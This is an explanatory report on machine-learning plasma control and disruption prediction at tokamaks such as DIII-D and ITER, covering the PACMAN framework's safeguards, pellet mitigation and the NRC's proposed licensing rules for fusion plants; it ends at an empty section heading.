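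The team trained four controllers, in two generations, using a simulator that models heat as well as magnetic fields. For the first generation, every simulated plasma started at a random temperature and then cooled, but in the real machine the heating beams kept the pressure higher. In a 3-second test, the controller held the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Total coil current was 15 percent lower than in the reference discharge, which also let the plasma expand.

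To train the second generation of controllers, the researchers scaled measured temperature and density profiles up or down for each simulated run. These controllers kept the plasma's centre within 1 centimetre of its target and its shape within 1.5 centimetres, even when the beam power changed or operators injected pellets into the plasma. The improvement came from more realistic training conditions, with no change to the learning method.

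The remaining error was in the position of the X-point, where magnetic field lines cross near the edge of the plasma. This position helps determine where escaping heat and particles strike the wall. In 11 discharges with the same target shape, the X-point was typically 0.4 centimetres off horizontally but 4 centimetres off vertically. The errors clustered around particular values, which Subbotin and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulator and the machine. More training in the same simulator would not remove errors caused by those differences.

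The average error over the whole boundary was mostly below 1.2 centimetres, but the error at the X-point was much larger. The statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of control in each discharge. The researchers chose that period to exclude sudden changes, which are often the hardest for a controller to handle.

A simulator that matches the machine perfectly today could be wrong after the next round of maintenance. DIII-D's engineers sometimes rewire the coils to change the plasma's shape, and each of these controllers works with only one wiring arrangement. Hardware also changes between discharges, and Nuclear News' *New ML framework predicts shifts between shots at DIII-D* (2026) describes a digital model of one of the machine's coil systems that researchers built to predict such changes.

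### How PACMAN checks its inputs and limits its commands

Each of these controllers was a separate project with its own software. PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) is a framework that lets many learned models and controllers run at DIII-D under common rules. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, set out the design in a preprint, and the journal *Nuclear Fusion* has since published a paper on it, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). The framework repeats four steps, typically every 20 milliseconds:

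1. It collects measurements and checks them for errors, such as a temperature that is not above zero, a reading that is too old, or a shape calculation that did not reach an answer.
2. It runs the models, which estimate the plasma's present state or predict what it will do. A model normally does not run if an essential measurement is missing or has failed its check.
3. Controllers turn the models' results into requests, such as more beam power or less gas. A controller makes no request if any of its inputs has an error.
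4. It compares the requests. If two conflict, it sends no command and informs the operators. It then holds every remaining command between a fixed minimum and maximum.

Models cannot exchange data with each other within a cycle, and neither can controllers. This prevents any of them from having to wait for another of its kind and lets engineers add or remove a component without redesigning the rest. The preprint describes five experiments.

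| Task | What the system adjusts | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and an insulating layer inside the plasma | Beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing | Aim of the microwaves | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; another controller uses the prediction | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beams | 0.65 ms |
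| Control how density and rotation vary across the plasma | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

The fixed limits cover beam and microwave power, gas valve voltages, microwave mirror angles and the currents in a set of correction coils. Many also exist in lower-level software, and PACMAN repeats them as a second barrier. Like the stopping-distance guard for a car, they are simple to check, and a model error cannot disable them because they use no estimate of the plasma's state.

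Fixed limits and input checks offer only partial protection. On a machine that can supply 20 megawatts of beam power, a limit stops a request for 30 megawatts but allows a request for 12 when the plasma can safely take only 8. Similarly, a check for recent, positive readings accepts data from a sensor that reads 10 percent low. A stronger guard would use separate sensors to estimate whether each command is safe for the plasma at that moment, but this is much harder to build and verify than a fixed limit.

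### Redirecting microwaves at 10 and 20 percent risk

PACMAN's tearing controller uses a learned model to predict tearing instabilities and a simple rule to respond to them. The model estimates the probability that an instability will begin within a period chosen by the operators. Normally, DIII-D's six gyrotrons drive current across a broad outer region of the plasma. In the example that Rothstein and colleagues give, when the probability rises above 10 percent, one gyrotron switches to the q = 2 surface, where its microwaves help to prevent tearing. A second switches above 20 percent, and so on.

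Under the threshold rule, acting at 10 percent makes sense if a missed instability is about nine times as bad as a needless switch. A higher threshold for the second gyrotron is reasonable, because each switch takes more of the current that the experiment needs elsewhere. The scheme depends on calibration, because no gyrotron moves if the model estimates the risk at 8 percent when it is really 15.

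The controller also smooths the probability over time, so that one bad reading does not redirect the microwaves. Suppose that every 10 milliseconds the smoothed value moves 5 percent of the way towards the latest reading. If the readings have been steady at 5 percent and a faulty measurement produces a single reading of 80 percent, the smoothed value rises only to 8.75 percent and the controller does not redirect the microwaves. If the risk has really risen to 80 percent, the smoothed value passes 10 percent after 20 milliseconds and 20 percent after 50.

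That delay is acceptable if the warning comes early enough. Re-aiming a mirror takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so in this example the second gyrotron would take effect 150 milliseconds after the jump. In one of the experiments, the model predicted the instability about 200 milliseconds in advance, which would leave 50 milliseconds to spare. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) reports warnings of more than 500 milliseconds, which would leave a much larger margin.

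*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025) reports that redirecting the microwaves in this way kept the plasma free of tearing in previously unstable conditions. The prediction model failed only in discharges 199602 and 199603, which ran at a lower plasma current. In both, an instability with a different pattern set off the tearing that the model was supposed to predict. This is another example of distribution shift, and PACMAN's input checks could not have caught it, because the sensors can work perfectly in an unfamiliar plasma. The researchers suggest giving future models data on magnetic fluctuations, which would reveal that kind of trigger.

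### When sending no command is dangerous

PACMAN sends no command when data is missing or requests conflict. Rothstein and colleagues chose this rule out of caution, but acknowledge that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". If the temperature measurements fail while the risk of tearing is rising, the controller stops redirecting the microwaves when they are needed. If one controller requests 5 megawatts of beam power and another requests 8, PACMAN sends neither command, though either might have been better than leaving the power unchanged.

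A robotaxi in trouble can usually stop, but a plasma can't be stopped safely all at once because it carries a large current and a great deal of heat. A safe shutdown reduces both gradually while keeping the plasma in position. Rothstein and colleagues suggest that future versions could start such a shutdown instead of doing nothing. The shutdown sequence would need its own reliable sensors and magnets, because it would often have to run after something else had failed.

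They also call the present rule for conflicts naive. Among other improvements, they propose letting one controller set the basic level of beam power while another makes small corrections to it, so that the two requests would add together instead of cancelling each other. Engineers would still need to limit the total.

PACMAN is also too slow to respond to some dangers. In a vertical displacement event, the plasma moves rapidly up or down and can disrupt in less than a millisecond, while PACMAN typically takes 20 milliseconds to complete one cycle. Faster, dedicated controllers therefore have to stabilize the plasma's vertical position, and PACMAN can manage slower processes such as heating only while those controllers are working.

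### From a few seconds to a power plant

A power plant would have to run for very long periods, whereas these controllers worked for seconds at a time. Suppose a learned controller completed 1,000 discharges of 5 seconds each without a failure, far more than any of these studies reports. That is 5,000 seconds of operation. By the 3/T rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as

3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0006 per second

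or one failure every 28 minutes. Such a record would be excellent for a research machine and useless as proof that a power plant could run for a month.

ITER's plasma would also respond less to changes in external heating. In DIII-D, almost all the heating comes from external sources, so a controller can change the pressure quickly by adjusting the beams. ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of external heating. About a fifth of the fusion power, 100 megawatts, would stay in the plasma and heat it, so external sources would supply only a third of the heating. Halving the external heating would at first reduce the total by only a sixth. A controller trained at DIII-D would therefore overestimate the effect of its commands.

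Controllers in a pilot plant would also have less information. Rothstein expects the plant's intense neutron radiation to degrade both the sensors and the equipment that acts on the plasma. The shielding around the plasma will leave less room for them. Under PACMAN's current rules, a controller that loses an essential measurement stops issuing commands, so a plant with failing sensors could lose its learned controllers one after another.

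According to the trade magazine COTS Journal, researchers at DIII-D have tried using a neural network that calculates how close the plasma is to its vertical stability limit and how uncertain that calculation is. The control system can then act more conservatively when the uncertainty is high. This helps only if the calculated uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest a stricter approach for power plants, which will run in a much narrower range of conditions than research machines. Engineers would train the controller for that range, define everything outside it as a failure, and let machine protection take over at the boundary. This amounts to an operational design domain for a plasma, and it is easier to enforce than one for a car because a plant's operators choose most of the conditions. But the protection system has to detect that the plasma has left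 the permitted range early enough for a controlled shutdown, and its sensors must survive the neutrons.

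## Predicting disruptions in large tokamaks

In a disruption, a tokamak plasma suddenly loses its heat and then its electric current. Research machines such as DIII-D routinely withstand disruptions, but ITER will hold far more energy. The *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) describes disruptions as the largest threat to ITER's research programme. ITER can limit the damage if warned a few hundredths of a second ahead, and researchers are training models to provide that warning.

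### How a plasma collapses

A disrupting plasma loses its heat first. An instability, often of the tearing type, breaks up the magnetic surfaces that hold the heat in. The heat then escapes to the wall in about a millisecond in today's machines and perhaps a few milliseconds in ITER. In recent experiments at ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, the plasma held about 0.6 megajoules (MJ) of heat. ITER's plasma will hold about 350 MJ at full power, according to *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy* (Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues, 2025), which is roughly the energy stored in a large electric car's battery. That is nearly 600 times as much heat as in the ASDEX Upgrade experiments, but ITER's plasma surface is only about 15 times larger.

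The current collapses next, because a plasma's electrical resistance rises as it cools, in proportion to its temperature to the power of −1.5. If the temperature falls by a factor of 1,000, the resistance rises by a factor of

1,000^1.5 ≈ 32,000

ITER's plasma will carry a current of up to 15 million amperes (MA), and the magnetic energy of a current grows with the square of the current. *Bayesian optimization of massive material injection for disruption mitigation in tokamaks* (2023) gives this energy as about 400 MJ in ITER and about 10 MJ in JET, a large European tokamak in England that closed in 2023.

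As the plasma current decays, it induces currents in the surrounding metal, and the machine's magnetic field exerts large forces on them. A faster collapse induces larger currents. If the collapse is too slow, the plasma has time to drift into the wall, and some of its current then flows through the structure. ITER's designers therefore want the current to take between 50 and 150 milliseconds to decay.

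The collapse also creates a strong electric field in the plasma. Some electrons gain energy from the field faster than they lose it in collisions, approach the speed of light and knock other electrons into the same state. The number of these runaway electrons grows exponentially with the initial plasma current, so a few that would be harmless at 1 MA could, at 15 MA, become a beam intense enough to melt the wall where it strikes.

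ITER Organization's *Disruption mitigation* warns that disruptions could cause severe melting inside the vessel and mechanical strain that could shorten the machine's life. ITER may be able to tolerate only one or two unmitigated disruptions above 8.4 MA in its lifetime, according to Strait, Barr and colleagues in *Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER*. In ARC, a power plant planned by the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a disruption could stop operation for months or longer, according to Wang, So and colleagues (2024) in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*.

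### Frozen pellets as a last resort

ITER's main defence will be 27 injectors that fire pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma. A standard pellet is 28.5 millimetres wide and 57 millimetres long. When the protection system sends a trigger, high-pressure gas drives the pellet against a slanted surface at up to about 500 metres per second, shattering it. The fragments reach the plasma within about 17 milliseconds of the trigger. The neon radiates the plasma's energy as light, which spreads the heat over the whole wall, and the hydrogen makes the plasma so dense that electrons collide too often to run away. Researchers have used prototype injectors on JET, DIII-D and the South Korean tokamak KSTAR, according to US ITER's *Disruption Mitigation* (2026).

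The plasma must absorb between 5 × 10²¹ and 3.5 × 10²² neon atoms to keep the forces on the vessel within limits. Too little neon makes the current decay too slowly, and too much makes it decay too fast.

A late alarm is less useful than an early one, but still better than none. For a full-power plasma, Jachmich and colleagues estimate that two pellets would be enough while it is still in its high-confinement state. Once the plasma has left that state, it absorbs only about 15 percent of the injected material instead of 78 percent, and preventing runaway electrons takes eight pellets. After the heat has escaped, pellets can still control how the current decays, but they cannot undo the damage from the heat.

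The protection system has more than 100,000 components, according to the ITER Organization, and needs up to half an hour to form new pellets. Even a mitigated disruption ends the experiment and puts considerable stress on the machine. Operators would therefore rather keep the plasma stable or, if they can't, ramp it down by gradually reducing its current and heat.

### From measurements to an alarm

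Most tokamaks trigger their protection when a single measurement, such as the strength of a magnetic disturbance, crosses a fixed limit. A learned predictor combines many measurements. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) compared several designs on past discharges from DIII-D, China's EAST and the retired US machine Alcator C-Mod.

Their main network receives quantities such as the plasma's pressure, its density relative to a known limit and the gap between its actual and programmed current. Every 5 milliseconds, one part of the network updates a summary of the whole discharge so far, and another processes the last 50 milliseconds in detail. Together they produce a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

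To train such a network, researchers label each moment of a past discharge. Labeling a moment 1 if a disruption followed within, say, 40 milliseconds and 0 otherwise gives opposite labels to plasmas 39 and 41 milliseconds from a disruption, though they look almost the same. Koshizuka and Yaguchi therefore made the label change gradually. In one version, it is 1 in the last 20 milliseconds before the disruption, 0.57 at 40 milliseconds, 0.15 at 80 and 0 at 120 or more. Gradual labels gave better alarms than abrupt ones on all three machines when the rest of the network stayed the same. However, the score is no longer the probability of a disruption within any fixed time, so engineers cannot compare it directly with a threshold based on costs.

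The researchers instead set the threshold using discharges held back from training, aiming for false alarms in about 1 percent of normal discharges. They used the F1 score to evaluate alarms raised at least 40 milliseconds before a disruption. This score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect system scores 1. The average was 0.78 on EAST but 0.38 on DIII-D. Three training runs on the DIII-D data that differed only in their random starting point scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61.

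All three DIII-D networks ranked discharges by risk fairly well, so much of the difference probably came from the threshold. The held-back DIII-D data contained 664 normal discharges, and 1 percent of those is fewer than seven, so a few unusual discharges could move the threshold a long way. The F1 score also understates how well the alarms would work in use, because it counts repeated alarms in one discharge as false, whereas a real machine would fire its pellets at the first alarm.

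*Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) reports that APODIS, a predictor that ran at JET, caught 85 percent of disruptions, with false alarms in 2.5 percent of discharges and an average warning time of 350 milliseconds. Some warnings can come too late even when the average is long enough. In a test of another predictor on EAST, 12 percent of alarms came less than 20 milliseconds ahead, which *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) attributes to disruptions that gave no earlier sign. Warning times may be longer on ITER because some instabilities develop more slowly in larger machines.

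Some false alarms also coincide with real problems in the plasma. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) reports that many false alarms at JET occurred within 200 milliseconds of a real instability that did not lead to a disruption.

### Testing a predictor on an unfamiliar machine

In *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a network on EAST and tested it on both EAST and J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak. The EAST test used 200 discharges, half of them disruptive. The J-TEXT test used 1,596, of which 296 were disruptive.

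| Training | Test machine | Disruptions caught | False alarms in normal discharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled EAST data | EAST | 91% | 10% |
| Labelled EAST data | J-TEXT | 99% | 91% |
| As above, after learning general patterns from unlabelled EAST data | J-TEXT | 79% | 56% |
| As above, plus adjusted simulations of J-TEXT | J-TEXT | 69% | 45% |

Without adaptation, the network classified nearly every J-TEXT plasma as about to disrupt. Liu and colleagues then simulated what J-TEXT's sensors would record and adjusted the signals to resemble real measurements. This reduced false alarms, but the network also missed more disruptions.

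The final network classified 57 percent of the J-TEXT discharges correctly. A system that never raised an alarm would have classified 81 percent correctly, because only 19 percent of the discharges disrupted. About 26 percent of the final network's alarms were correct, only a little above that disruption rate. Liu and colleagues did not report how early the alarms came. The method may improve with more simulations, but this result would not justify relying on it to protect a new machine.

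### The training data ITER cannot afford

The public databases contain more than 1,200 disruptions from DIII-D and 4,500 from EAST. ITER cannot collect nearly that many at high current, because a few unmitigated disruptions could ruin it. The need for a reliable predictor is therefore greatest early in a large machine's operation, when there is the least data to train one.

Mitigated disruptions would supply some training examples, since the warning signs appear before the pellets are fired. However, firing pellets ends the discharge whether or not the plasma would have disrupted, so nobody can be sure that the alarm was right. A predictor trained on its own past alarms could learn to repeat the false ones.

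One approach is to take a predictor developed on smaller machines and add a little data from the new one. In tests that Strait and colleagues describe, adding one disruptive and one normal discharge from the new machine significantly improved accuracy. But two discharges cannot represent every cause of disruption, and ITER will have some that smaller machines lack, such as instabilities driven by the heat of its own fusion reactions.

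Limits based on physics need fewer examples. After a tearing instability stops rotating, the risk of disruption depends partly on how strongly the current is concentrated near the plasma's centre and how tightly the magnetic field lines twist near its edge. Researchers at DIII-D combined the two in a single ratio and set a limit of 0.28. According to *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes* (2016), this limit missed 5 percent of disruptions and gave 10 percent false alarms with at least 20 milliseconds' warning, or 7 and 11 percent with 100 milliseconds' warning. Engineers can see why such an alarm went off. But the limit covers only disruptions that follow this kind of instability, and the value of 0.28 comes from DIII-D, so ITER's engineers would have to check it too.

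ITER also plans to increase its current in steps. In its first campaign, operators will deliberately cause disruptions at low current, measure the forces and heat, and revise the limits before going higher. A temporary tungsten wall will make these tests safer. The current should reach the full 15 MA during the campaign, but the plasma's heat is not expected to exceed about 60 MJ, roughly a sixth of the full-power value. A predictor trained on data from that campaign will therefore lack examples at full heat.

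Even a small step up in current can change the risk considerably. When JET's operators raised the current from 3 to 3.5 MA in one type of experiment, the share of discharges that disrupted rose from about 20 to 50 percent, according to *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025). Lehnen (2013), of the ITER Organization, warned that each step would begin with too few statistics and would need an understanding of the physics to make up for the missing data. Raising the current gradually is still the soundest of these approaches, because it produces data from ITER itself while mistakes are tolerable. Physics-based limits can protect the machine while those data accumulate.

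### Planning the ramp-down in advance

Ramping down a plasma can itself cause a disruption. In JET's record-breaking high-performance campaign, most disruptions happened while operators were ending the discharge. If the current falls too quickly, for example, the plasma may become too dense for the current that remains.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan ramp-downs for SPARC, an 8.7 MA tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. They trained a network in a fast simulator with randomly varied physics, then used it to generate a library of ramp-downs for different conditions. Engineers would check each plan in a more accurate simulator before loading it into the machine. The network would never control the plasma directly, which avoids many of the problems of verifying a learned controller. Under the strictest settings, some plans exceeded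 the limit on how fast the plasma may lose heat. The researchers suspect that no plan could have met the limit in those cases.

Wang, Pau and colleagues tested a similar method on TCV. They trained a model on 311 past ramp-downs, only five of them from high-performance plasmas, and used it to plan new ones. In the standard ramp-down from 140,000 amperes, the plasma had disrupted with about 80,000 amperes still flowing. One of the new plans also failed, because small errors in the plasma's distance from the inner wall made the plasma vertically unstable. After the team included such errors in training, later plans withstood them.

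The team then raised the current to 170,000 amperes, where TCV had no high-performance ramp-down data, and predicted the plasma's behaviour in advance. Both attempts at this current succeeded, and they were among five high-performance discharges in a row that ended at low current and energy. Five successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 percent, and ITER's current will be almost 90 times larger.

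A ramp-down also needs a much earlier warning than the pellets do. In the SPARC study the current could fall by at most 3 MA per second, so going from 8.7 MA to the target of 2 MA would take

(8.7 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.2 seconds

Koshizuka and Yaguchi's networks were much worse at telling disruptive discharges from normal ones 300 milliseconds ahead than 40 milliseconds ahead. Unless predictors improve greatly at longer warning times, many alarms will leave only enough time to inject pellets.

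### What a badly calibrated predictor costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless shutdown by pellets costs one hour of operation and a missed disruption costs 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. If the pellets prevent all the damage, the threshold rule says to fire them when the risk exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + 2,000) ≈ 0.05 percent

Suppose engineers calibrate a predictor when 20 percent of discharges disrupt, and keep using it after a rise in current makes 50 percent disrupt, as at JET. The odds of disruption have quadrupled, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the predictor's scores otherwise behave as before, a situation it rates at 0.03 percent now carries a risk of about 0.12 percent. The table gives the expected loss over 10,000 such situations.

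| | True risk 0.03% | True risk 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 3 missed disruptions, 6,000 hours | 12 missed disruptions, 24,000 hours |
| Fire the pellets every time | About 10,000 hours | About 10,000 hours |

The predictor outputs 0.03 percent in both cases, so the system continues without firing the pellets. That is the right choice at the lower current, but at the higher current it loses 14,000 more hours than firing them would.

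Engineers would struggle to detect this error from ITER's own record. By the 3/T rule, they would need to observe about 6,000 such situations without a disruption to show that the risk is below 0.05 percent. Until engineers have better evidence, they should set the threshold low and accept more needless shutdowns. They can't set it arbitrarily low, because false alarms in 10 percent of normal discharges would cut short about a tenth of ITER's experiments and stress the machine each time.

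### How far predictors are from ITER's requirements

In one scenario that Strait and colleagues describe, ITER must limit disruptions to 1 percent of its discharges by the time it reaches full power. The protection system would have to mitigate 95 to 99 percent of those disruptions, leaving 1 to 5 unmitigated per 10,000 discharges. The system may need only about 30 milliseconds of warning before the heat escapes.

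Several predictors can warn that early, but they miss too many disruptions. With the sensitivity of APODIS, ITER would have 15 unmitigated disruptions per 10,000 discharges even if the pellets always worked. With the sensitivity of Liu and colleagues' final network on J-TEXT, it would have 31. The limit of 0.28 at DIII-D caught 95 percent of disruptions, but only for plasmas in which an instability had already stopped rotating. The injectors can also fail, and if they work 98 percent of the time, the alarm has to catch 97 percent of disruptions to meet even the lower target.

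The limit on how often plasmas disrupt may be harder to meet. In the public databases, 14.5 percent of discharges disrupted on DIII-D, 21.6 percent on Alcator C-Mod and 31.4 percent on EAST. Research machines often explore unstable conditions on purpose, so ITER should do better. But if its plasmas disrupted as often as DIII-D's, mitigating 99 percent of disruptions would still leave 14 or 15 unmitigated per 10,000 discharges, about three times the maximum in ITER's scenario.

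## How fusion plants are licensed and kept safe if plasma control fails

A disruption can badly damage a tokamak, but it also ends the fusion reaction. The danger to people is that the damage could let the plant's radioactive material escape. Largely for this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed on 26 February 2026 to license fusion plants under its rules for radioactive materials instead of its rules for reactors.

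### Why the reaction stops by itself

In a fission reactor, each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. This chain reaction can sustain itself, so operators need control rods or some other means of stopping it. Even after the reaction stops, radioactive decay in the fuel produces about 6 percent of the reactor's full heat output, and without cooling the fuel can melt.

Fusion has no chain reaction. Nuclei fuse only while the plasma is extremely hot and well confined, and the plasma constantly loses heat. At full power, ITER's 350 megajoules of heat will drain away at about 150 megawatts, so without any heating the plasma would cool in roughly

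350 ÷ 150 ≈ 2.3 seconds

A disruption removes the plasma's heat much faster. The plasma also contains less than a gram of fuel at any moment, while a fission core contains enough for a year or more. The surrounding metal still produces some decay heat, but the NRC does not expect this to require emergency cooling systems, according to the text of its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026).

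### The hazards that remain

| Hazard | How it could harm people | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel | Enters the body through the lungs, mouth or skin | Sealed systems and equipment that removes tritium from the air |
| Activated materials, which neutrons have made radioactive | Irradiate maintenance workers and become radioactive waste | Shielding and remote handling |
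| Dust that the plasma knocks off the vessel wall | Carries tritium and activated metal into the air if the vessel leaks | Vacuum vessel and filters |
| Neutrons and gamma rays during operation | Irradiate anyone near the machine | Thick walls and locked doors |
| Energy stored in the magnets | Can cause electrical arcs that burn through other equipment | Circuits that drain the magnets safely |

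Nobody knows yet how much tritium a commercial plant will hold. The NRC expects ITER to have at most 4,000 grams, or about 40 million curies (a unit of radioactivity). Companies have told the agency to expect about 500 to 1,000 grams (5 to 10 million curies) in their own plants. NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power*, written before the proposed rule came out, put the expected amount at less than 100 grams.

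The magnets still hold energy after the plasma is gone. ITER's magnets will store about 51 gigajoules, roughly the energy released by 12 tonnes of TNT and more than 100 times the magnetic energy of the plasma current. If part of a coil stops superconducting, its resistance turns the stored energy into heat, and protective circuits must quickly divert that energy into external resistors. The liquid helium that cools the coils can also suffocate workers if it leaks and evaporates. The NRC's proposal covers only radioactive material, so such accidents fall under ordinary workplace law.

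### From a bad command to a radiation dose

For a bad control command to expose the public to radiation, several things would have to go wrong in turn:

1. The command gets past the actuator limits and machine protection, and the plasma hits the wall.
2. The heat, or a beam of runaway electrons, melts through to a cooling channel. Steam enters the vessel and stirs up dust and tritium.
3. The vacuum vessel leaks, or one of the many pipes and ducts that pass through it does.
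4. The building fails to contain the leak because its ventilation or tritium-removal equipment is not working.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad commands cause 10 severe disruptions a year. One in 1,000 of these opens a cooling channel, the vessel then leaks in 1 case in 100, and the building fails to contain 1 leak in 100. The rate of releases is

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million per year

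A controller that lost the plasma twice as often would double this rate. But if whatever made the vessel leak also disabled the building's equipment in 1 case in 5, the rate would rise twentyfold. Keeping the barriers independent therefore protects the public more than improving the controller does. A poor controller could still weaken the barriers, because repeated disruptions strain the vessel.

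Keeping the plasma going can sometimes be dangerous. If a cooling pipe outside the vessel breaks while the plasma is burning, the wall it cools can overheat until the cooling channels inside the wall fail. Tritium and dust could then escape from the vessel through the broken pipe. A controller trained to keep the plasma stable might keep it burning when it should be shut down. The plant therefore needs a way to end the plasma that does not depend on the controller, such as a separate valve that lets in gas, even though a sudden shutdown may damage the machine.

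Fewer things have to go wrong for workers to be harmed, because someone standing beside a running machine would receive a high dose even if nothing leaked. The NRC's *Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses*, the draft guidance for applicants, recommends interlocks that sound or display an alarm and stop the machine if anyone enters. These interlocks must work regardless of what the plasma controller commands. A poor controller could also harm workers indirectly, since more damage inside the vessel would require more repairs among radioactive parts.

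### Why the NRC chose its materials rules

In January 2023, the NRC's staff gave the commissioners three options for regulating fusion plants: the reactor rules, the rules for "byproduct material", or a hybrid that would apply the reactor rules only to the more hazardous designs. Byproduct material includes most radioactive substances other than nuclear fuel, and the rules for it, known as Part 30, already cover devices ranging from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators.

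The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff recommended the hybrid approach, but in April 2023 the commissioners voted unanimously for Part 30, according to Mondaq's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Unanimously Votes To Separate Fusion Energy Regulation* (2023). Congress reinforced that choice in 2024 by defining the radioactive material that fusion machines produce as byproduct material.

The main argument for Part 30 is that its requirements match the hazards. Reactor rules deal with runaway chain reactions and melting fuel, neither of which can happen in the fusion machines now under development. The NRC says these machines contain no fissile material, stop without intervention in an accident and need no active cooling afterwards. It also expects credible accidents to give a person offsite a dose of less than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), about three years' natural background radiation for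 an average American.

Supporters also cite the record of state regulators, who have overseen fusion research machines under compatible rules for more than 25 years and, according to the NRC, have done so safely. Those machines were laboratory-scale, so their record is limited evidence about the safety of a power plant with up to a kilogram of tritium. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines* reports that fusion companies lobbied for the materials approach. Mondaq's account comes from Pillsbury, a law firm that also campaigned for it. The companies and the firm have an interest in cheaper licensing, but that does not make the physical argument wrong.

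### What an applicant must show

The proposed rule requires an application to include:

- a general description of the machine
- a summary of operating and emergency procedures for radiation safety, including interlocks, shielding and radiation monitors
- the qualifications and responsibilities of the people in charge of radiation safety
- the training that staff will receive
- a plan for inspection and maintenance
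- a method for keeping track of radioactive material

The applicant must also show that it has adequate training and plans to safely operate and eventually dismantle the machine. If the design doesn't fit the standard description of radiation protection, the applicant can explain how it differs and why it is still safe. The applicant must normally submit an environmental report as well. After issuing a licence, the NRC makes periodic unannounced inspections, according to its *Draft Environmental Assessment for the Proposed Rule* (2026).

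This flexibility makes sense while 29 US companies are pursuing very different designs. But few of the requirements specify how any part must perform, so much depends on how well the reviewer understands the machine.

### The 1 rem test

An existing rule requires applicants to consider an accidental release if they will hold more than a listed quantity of unsealed radioactive material. The listed quantity for tritium is 20,000 curies, or about 2 grams. A plant with 5 to 10 million curies of tritium would hold 250 to 500 times that amount.

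Such an applicant must either show that a release would give nobody offsite more than 1 rem (the thyroid has a separate limit) or submit an emergency plan for responding to a release. A plant with a higher estimated dose can still get a licence.

The 20,000-curie threshold assumes that half of the tritium escapes, and that this would give someone near the plant about 1 rem. On the same assumptions, a plant with 10 million curies could avoid an emergency plan only if the share that could escape were no more than

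10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.1 percent

Applicants can use assumptions that fit their own plant. A more distant site boundary gives the tritium more room to disperse, and storing it in separate vessels limits how much one accident can release. Its chemical form also matters, because tritium gas gives a far smaller dose than water containing the same amount of tritium.

If the dose stays under 1 rem even when the applicant assumes that the plasma controller does the worst thing possible, the regulator has little need to examine the software. But if the dose stays under 1 rem only when the controller prevents damage to the vessel, the controller is a safety system. It would then need evidence of reliability that does not yet exist for any learned controller.

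### No rules for AI or plasma control software

The proposed rule does not mention AI or the software that controls the plasma, and the draft guidance's sections on access control, shielding and fire protection contain no requirements for such software. The guidance mainly covers how to keep radioactive material "controlled, confined, and shielded". By contrast, a company applying to build a fission reactor must show that the software in its protection system meets detailed engineering standards.

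The NRC could still ask about a learned controller. Applicants must describe any other "components or systems used to control radiation and radioactive material". A plasma controller arguably fits, since it helps determine how many neutrons the machine produces. But a company could argue that the phrase covers only shielding and tritium equipment. The agency can also request more information about any application and attach conditions to a licence.

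Leaving AI out of the proposed rule is reasonable as long as a plant's barriers protect people whatever the controller does. However, the rule does not explicitly require applicants to say whether their barriers do this. The NRC could fix that by asking each applicant to list every accident in which its dose estimate depends on the plasma controller working correctly. The NRC would then need to examine the software only for those accidents.

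### State regulators will license most plants

The NRC accepted comments on the proposal until 27 May 2026. It had planned to issue the final rule in October 2026, NS Energy reported, but news coverage up to late November did not mention one. The law gives the agency until the end of 2027 to issue it.

Most companies will apply to a state regulator rather than the NRC. When the NRC published its proposal, 39 states had agreements to regulate radioactive materials within their borders, and 38 of those agreements covered the kind that fusion machines produce. The NRC gives up its authority over this material in those states and calls the arrangement "not a delegated program", but it still reviews each state's programme periodically.

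On 9 June 2026, Tennessee became the first state with rules written specifically for fusion, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). Massachusetts and Washington have issued approvals under their existing rules. Once the federal rule is final, states will have three years to adopt the parts the NRC requires.

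States would have to adopt only limited parts of the federal rules. They would have to copy the definition of a fusion machine almost word for word and follow the main aims of the application requirements. They would not have to require applicants to show adequate training and planning for safe operation, or to submit the environmental report required under federal rules, though several states have their own environmental laws. Two states could therefore examine the same plasma controller very differently, and a small radiation office may have nobody who can assess it. A shared team of control software specialists would help, because few states will receive enough applications to need their own.

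### Objections to the lighter rules

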